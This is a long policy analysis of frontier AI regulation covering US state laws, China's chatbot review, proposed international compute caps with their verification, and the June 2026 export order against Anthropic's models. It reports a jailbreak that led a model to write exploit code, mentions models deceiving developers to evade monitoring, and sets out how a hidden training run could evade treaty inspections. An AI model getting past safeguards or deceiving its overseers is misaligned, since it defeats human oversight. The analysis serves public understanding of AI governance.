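Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His veto therefore seems unlikely to have been a simple rejection of frontier regulation. His objection to thresholds also seems unlikely to have been the decisive reason, because a year later he signed a law that used the same compute threshold and exempted more companies. The later law left out the shutdown requirement, the conditions on starting a training run, the yearly audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which were also the provisions that mattered most to industry.

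### The turn against regulation in 2025

By the time California's legislators tried again, federal policy had reversed. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. Trump revoked it, and three days later he signed another order asking his advisers for a plan to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI.

On 20 January 2025, the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Anyone could download its weights. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of Biden's. DeepSeek put the chip cost of V3's final run at $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier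 experiments. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison is apt because, as in 1957, a rival's success shocked Americans without injuring anyone, and many concluded that their country had to move faster. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. At an AI summit in Paris two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

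DeepSeek's release of R1 probably strengthened a change that was already under way. It cannot explain why Trump revoked Biden's order, because he had promised to do so months earlier and signed the revocation before most politicians had heard of R1. Supporters of export controls responded to the release by arguing that America should sell China fewer chips. The administration restricted sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, in April and allowed them again in July. Speeding up AI development at home was compatible with restricting exports, and both policies treated AI mainly as a contest with China. R1 made the politics worse for advocates of training limits. It also weakened their technical case, because a capable model had been trained with compute well below every legal threshold.

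European governments changed course too. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for AI, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The attempts to block state laws

With no federal law in prospect, AI companies and their allies in Congress tried to preempt state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by one vote, with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The provision would have applied to rules on deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier models. Because it was so broad, it drew many opponents, including state attorneys general of both parties, child-safety groups, musicians worried about cloned voices,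 and 17 Republican governors.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Critics said the exemptions were too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

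The 99 votes to remove the provision overstate opposition to preemption, because they include senators who still wanted it. Cruz voted for removal because by then he had lost. Still, the vote shows that a broad ban on state laws, with no federal rules in their place, could not pass. A coalition that defends state laws on voice cloning and child safety also protects rules on frontier models, even if many of its members have little interest in those rules.

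A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order could not itself cancel any state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law days after the order, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

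### SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois audit

Newsom signed California's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. Wiener wrote this bill too, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains or starts training such a model has some duties, but most of the law applies only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

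Large developers must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage because a model helped someone with weapons of mass destruction, committed crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or escaped human control. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model.

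SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Biden's order called for more information about training itself, while the EU exempts much internal use. California officials can read the summaries and pass on incident reports, but they cannot order a company to stop using a model internally or to halt its next training run.

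Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A model breaking into another company's network would not usually count if nobody was hurt and the model hid nothing from its developer.

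SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned. It equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. Bad publicity may deter companies more than a Californian fine, and so may SB 53's protection for employees who report serious dangers.

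New York's legislature initially passed a much stronger bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* puts the original fines at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

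Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It follows California's law closely, cuts the maximum fines by 90% and contains no ban on risky releases. In both states, the governor insisted on a disclosure law after the legislature had passed a standard for the safety of the model itself.

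The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. More unusually, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and a payment towards the regulator's costs. This is a registration requirement, although the wording alone resembles a training licence. Developers need only list their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and officials have no grounds under the law for rejecting a company whose models look dangerous. A future legislature could turn the requirement into a licence by adding conditions, and the office that would run it already exists inside the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers.

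Illinois requires the same kind of registration under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Enrolled*, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file. The state must publish the names of the large developers that file, which should provide the first official count of the companies covered by the three state laws. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies covered. The revenue test excludes start-ups and universities, however much compute they use.

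The Illinois law's main addition is an outside audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law and have adequate internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, prohibits payment that depends on the findings, and lets the auditor see the unredacted documents. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

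An audit of this kind tests whether a company keeps its promises, so a developer that follows a weak safety plan could pass, while one that falls short of an ambitious plan might fail. The states can still enforce a training limit that a company sets for itself. If its framework commits it to halting training when a model shows a certain ability, all three states can fine it for continuing. But the company can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

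John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach. The institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Newsom's veto message is compatible with the same argument, since reports would supply some of the evidence he found lacking. But none of these laws sets out what officials should do if the evidence is alarming. They could warn the public, refer the reports to federal agencies or ask for new legislation, all of which would take longer than many training runs.

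State laws can still affect the whole country. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three similar laws a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The Trump administration strongly opposed the Illinois law, according to Levi and colleagues. All three laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but Illinois requires that rule to include independent audits.

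### South Korea, Britain and China

South Korea adopted the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least that much compute must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and be able to respond to accidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

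Britain has relied on voluntary testing. Companies let its AI Security Institute test frontier models, often before release. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but later postponed the legislation. The institute has more technical staff than most regulators and can publish a damaging report, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, delay a release or stop training.

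China has come closest to requiring a release licence. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Before launch, the provider must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although this is officially a filing, officials test the service, ask for changes and can withhold registration. A company that launches without registration risks an order to suspend the service.

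A technical standard published in February 2024 lists 31 risks that providers have to check for, from subverting state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. Providers may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful.

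By the end of March 2025, China's regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. The EU's list of models with systemic risk would be a tenth as long, because China's test depends on who can use a service, not on compute. A company must register a small chatbot that is open to the public, but not a much larger model that it uses only for research, internally or for customers abroad.

DeepSeek and its competitors came close to the frontier while China required government review of models before release. That is evidence against a common objection to licensing, that such reviews would cripple a country's AI industry. China's experience is weaker evidence that licensing would reduce catastrophic risk. The tests are mainly for censorship, and a sample of 2,000 questions can measure whether a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects far more easily than whether a model would deceive its developer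 or help a skilled attacker. The rules give officials a reason to inspect training data, but no power to limit how much compute a company uses to train on it.

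## Proposals for an international cap or ban, and how it could be checked

No current law caps training compute, and a cap in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, so several groups have drafted international limits. The most detailed draft comes from MIRI, whose staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft sets out what governments would have to count, inspect and forbid to enforce a cap, which makes it useful even to people who find that forecast too pessimistic.

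### A draft treaty, a licensing plan and a short demand

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty between the United States and China that other states would join later. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 FLOP and the cap would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models can no longer be recalled.

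This is a severe limit. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V3, and xAI used roughly 500 times as much for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute. They point out that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below what its members already had, which forced them to scrap dozens of warships. Under the proposed treaty, companies could keep running existing models, and its technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

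The draft also restricts research, because a compute cap would do little if algorithms kept improving. The restricted research includes methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish work that the treaty's officials classed as prohibited. This may be the hardest part for a democracy to accept. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

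MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes penalties that start with extra monitoring, escalate to sanctions and, as a last resort, include cyber or military strikes on a facility. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a record of several years of solving alignment problems and agreed on methods for making a superintelligence safe.

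*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions to stop rivalry from undoing those laws, and finally develop a science of controllable AI. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), sent to the White House, sets out the national laws. Developers would need a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need one above 10^17 operations a second, about the capacity of 100 H100 chips. Companies building products on a licensed model would need a third type of licence.

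ControlAI would also ban four things outright, whatever the compute:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks
- AI whose developer cannot make a strong case that it will stay under control
- AI that can escape its intended environment
- AI that improves other AI

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would let the regulator withdraw licences, delete models and pursue criminal charges. The ban on AI that improves AI would immediately affect the leading developers, because they already use their models to build the next ones. A regulator could enforce the ban on superhuman AI only by guessing which training runs would produce it.

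The third proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence call for a ban, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban would last at least until both scientists broadly agreed that developers could keep superintelligence safe and under control and the public strongly supported building it (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

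The statement sets no compute limit and does not specify who would decide that scientists agree or that the public approves. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. Read that way, it resembles a training licence whose conditions nobody can yet meet. The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation. That result does not support the conclusion of the institute's Max Tegmark that 95 percent do not want a race to superintelligence, because the other 95 percent include people who are undecided or want only modest rules.

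Proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, also put its moratorium at 10^24 FLOP. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggests 10^27, which is above every training run with a public estimate. Aguirre would have the United States pause first and lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding rules only for loss of control and for biological, cyber or military misuse. It follows the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger everyone and left the rest to national law.

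### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Governments would not trust each other to keep to a cap, so they would need to verify compliance. Verification starts with hardware, which is much harder to hide than software. The table shows how far each verification method had developed, based mostly on Scher and colleagues.

| What inspectors want to know | Main methods | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
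| Where new chips go | Monitoring chip and memory factories, and tracking every sale | Feasible now for the main suppliers, harder for China's own factories |
| Where large data centres are | Satellite images, power use, public reports | Work now above 100,000 chips, and probably above 10,000 |
| Where small clusters are | Sales records, police powers, informants | Doubtful at 1,000 chips, quite difficult below 100 |
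| Whether chips are training a model | Inspectors on site, power and network measurements, slow cables between chips | Usable now, but only with constant physical access |
| The same, from a distance | Tamper-resistant features in the chips | Need two to five years of development, then time to make or refit chips |
| What an existing model is working on | Monitoring its inputs and outputs | Unproven |
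| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers, spying | Old methods, with unknown reliability for AI |

New chips are the easiest to count. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Taiwan complicates this because neither the United States nor China recognises it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that lets international nuclear inspectors work in Taiwan even though it doesn't belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

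Chips already sold are a bigger problem than new ones. New chips will soon outnumber them, but the risk depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. Governments would have to go through distributors' records, question the technicians who build data centres, and require owners to report their chips.

Each treaty member would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). The register would list each cluster's location, chip types and, where possible, serial numbers. Members would update it every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are under the same owners, but smaller clusters might have to move into shared buildings, where their owners would use them remotely.

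A member that suspected cheating could ask for a short-notice inspection, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve it. The council would at first include only the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. As worded, this would apparently let a government block an inspection of its own data centres.

Local officials might also deceive their own government. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local authorities under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. A province with a successful AI company would have similar reasons to hide a cluster.

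### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would need to check how chips are used as well as count them, because the same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow connections between chips, which would let owners run finished models but make large training runs impractical. They could also compare the owner's declared work with the power consumed, and rerun samples of that work to see whether the results match. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

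These checks need people on site, because owners could probably defeat the security features in today's chips. A 2024 study estimated that more secure features would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on them by late 2025. Military and intelligence agencies would get lighter inspections to protect their secrets, so their data centres would be the obvious places to cheat.

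Checking what an existing model is working on is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could largely set this problem aside because models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption has become harder to defend. By September 2026, Amodei was citing AI systems' growing part in building their successors as a reason to slow down. A treaty signed now would leave those systems running on approved chips, where they could look for better algorithms even if inspectors confirmed that nobody was training a new model.

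Evidence of banned research would come mainly from people. The leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them, notice when they change jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Treaty members would protect whistleblowers and could offer them money and asylum. The United States and China would also keep spying on each other. A secret project would need some of the few hundred critical staff, any of whom could expose it. This safeguard is probably weaker in China, since an American engineer can talk to a newspaper at far less risk than a Chinese one.

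### A hidden run on 1,000 chips

Suppose a government wants to break MIRI's cap in secret. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them do 4 × 10^17. The smallest run that reaches the cap would take

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $31 million. With their servers and cooling, they would draw a little over a megawatt, about as much as a thousand American homes, and that load would not stand out in an industrial district. A 29-day run would also fit between two updates of the chip register, and four such runs would fit into the 120 days allowed for the first update.

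Scher and colleagues become unsure that a cluster would be found once it is as small as 1,000 chips. With 100 chips, the run would be harder to spot but would have to stay hidden for more than nine months. With 16 chips, which nobody would have to declare, it would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume less precise, faster arithmetic. An evader could also split 1,000 chips among 63 sites with no more than 16 each. The treaty would count them as one cluster if they worked together, but no single site would look suspicious. Slow connections between the sites would make training inefficient, and the draft bans research into solving that problem.

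A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve little today, since anyone can already download models trained with more compute. The danger grows as algorithms improve. The next table shows how many chips a 29-day run would need to match what 10^24 FLOP can do at the start of the period. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute required falls to a third each year, while Epoch AI's best guess is that it falls to a tenth.

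| Years of progress | Chips needed, at threefold a year | Chips needed, at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 333 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 10 |
| 3 | 37 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | Less than 1 |

At the slower rate, threefold a year, the job would fit on 16 undeclared chips in just under four years. At the faster rate, tenfold a year, it would fit in under two. An evader could also do more with the original 1,000 chips. After three years at the slower rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP achieves now. At the faster rate, it would match a current run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute of Grok 4.

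The treaty's officials could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. The cap therefore depends on the research ban, the hardest part to verify. The experiments on the transformer indicate that small groups may gain less from new algorithms than these averages suggest, which would give inspectors more time.

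### Would a slowdown give China the lead?

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that it would hand leadership in AI to China. Their argument has four premises:

1. The United States is ahead.
2. If it slowed down, China would not.
3. The first country to build much more capable AI would gain a large and lasting advantage.
4. A Chinese advantage would be worse than the dangers that a slowdown might avoid.

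In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, though the true gap may be larger because this comparison leaves out unreleased models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A unilateral pause of a year would therefore probably use up the whole lead. But catching up is easier than going ahead, especially if Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, as Anthropic says three of them have. Once they caught up with the paused American companies, they would have no stronger models to copy.

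China's intentions are less clear. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. China already reviews public chatbots before launch. None of this commits it to a training cap or to admitting foreign inspectors, and a government that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in urging caution on the country that is ahead. But the lack of a treaty is hard to blame on China alone, because the American president rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week.

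Campaigners mostly dispute the claim about a lasting advantage. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. This argument is convincing only to people who think loss of control is fairly likely. Someone who expects the first developer to keep control will still see a large advantage in being first. AI far short of superintelligence could also decide a cyber conflict or a war.

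The comparison in the fourth premise depends on the kind of slowdown. The argument is strong against a unilateral pause, unless the pause is short or conditional like Aguirre's. It is much weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, provided each can detect cheating before the other gains from it. Scher and colleagues admit that even their treaty would give up America's technological lead, which they accept because they consider a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. They also warn that a deal between the two countries alone would probably last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

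A treaty could also become less attractive to China over time. The threat of losing access to foreign chips and equipment gives China a reason to comply, but that threat weakens as China builds its own supply chain. This is a reason for the United States to negotiate early if it intends to negotiate.

### Would unused hardware cause a jump?

Another worry is that computing power would accumulate during a pause and progress would jump when the pause ended, a problem researchers call a hardware overhang. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. If capacity grew at the same rate through a two-year pause, a developer could then start a run 25 times larger than the last one, without having learned anything from runs of intermediate size.

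A real pause would probably leave a smaller backlog, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. Demand for running existing models would still keep chip factories busy. The obvious remedy is to raise the cap gradually, and one proposal would do so by a small amount every day. MIRI's draft would also let the executive council limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. In July 2026 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed slowing AI development instead of halting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one.

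The more serious problem is that a government might abandon the treaty openly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that had only been running approved models could pass the 10^24 cap in about seven hours, and could complete a run the size of Grok 4 in about 145 days. Other countries would have less than five months to respond, although the owner would first have to replace any slow cables, which inspectors would notice. Scher and colleagues considered proposing that countries destroy the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people could no longer use existing AI.

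### The United Nations and the US–China hotline

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists the main events. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face breach, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected international governance. On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

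Guterres' call came closest of these to a limit on training, but he has no power to impose one. Aguirre welcomed the calls and asked for much more, including licences both before development and before release, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Aguirre also suggested keeping companies that fail basic safety requirements out of national markets, which countries could do without waiting for a treaty.

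Xi's state visit to Washington the same week produced smaller but more concrete commitments. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed incident warnings with Chinese officials before the visit, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

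MIRI's own plan for reaching a treaty begins with steps of this size. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only later. The September agreement provides the channel but, like the warning convention that followed Chernobyl, restricts nothing. Advance notice of training runs would be an easy next step, because it needs no inspectors and each government could compare the other's notices with what its intelligence agencies see.

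## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models three days after their release. No American law required a company to get permission before releasing a model, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any such requirement.

### Claude Mythos and the reaction in Washington

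On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public (InfoQ, 2026). The model had found thousands of software flaws that attackers could use to break into systems (The Deep Dive, *Anthropic Splits Its Most Powerful Model Into Public and Restricted Tiers*). Through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders, Anthropic gave a preview version to about 150 organisations (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, 2026).

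The disclosure injured nobody, but it worried British and American officials. British financial regulators issued warnings about the model (TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*). The disclosure reportedly divided White House staff over how strong government oversight should be, and Fast Company Middle East credits it with helping to prompt an executive order. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", which would have required a licence to release a model.

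This was a sharp turn for an administration that in December had sought a "minimally burdensome" national framework (*AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*). Trump was due to sign the new order on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). The lobbying firm BGR reports that he pulled out hours beforehand, apparently after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), so the disagreement was probably about how long and how demanding a voluntary review should be.

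### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the scaled-back order on 2 June. Much of the text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the security of government computers and a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3, on frontier models, gave several agencies 60 days to do two things.

They had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Unlike the compute thresholds in California and the EU, this one depends on a capability, so a developer cannot be sure before a training run whether the finished model will qualify.

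The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to the trusted partners, not from the public release as news reports usually say, so the public might wait longer.

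The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This means only that section 3 creates no licensing power, though White House officials have described it as a bar on licensing. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law, which included the Commerce Department's authority over exports. The law firm Ropes & Gray doubted that the order was purely voluntary for a different reason. Its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to the classified benchmarks and the review window as a substantial system for checking models before release.

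### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that blocked potentially dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Before the launch, testers from the American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, though the British institute had made progress towards one.

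Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Their report reached the administration, where it raised fears about China's access to the model, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026).

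At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties for violations (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*), but it gave no details of the evidence.

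Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The rule applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

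The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Sacks, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, described the flaws as minor and already known, and called the order a misunderstanding.

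Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the attack code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If a Chinese model could already do this, blocking Fable 5 would have denied China very little. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. There is less public evidence on whether Anthropic dismissed a warning, which is a separate part of the government's complaint.

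On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked when his department had first raised its concerns, whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

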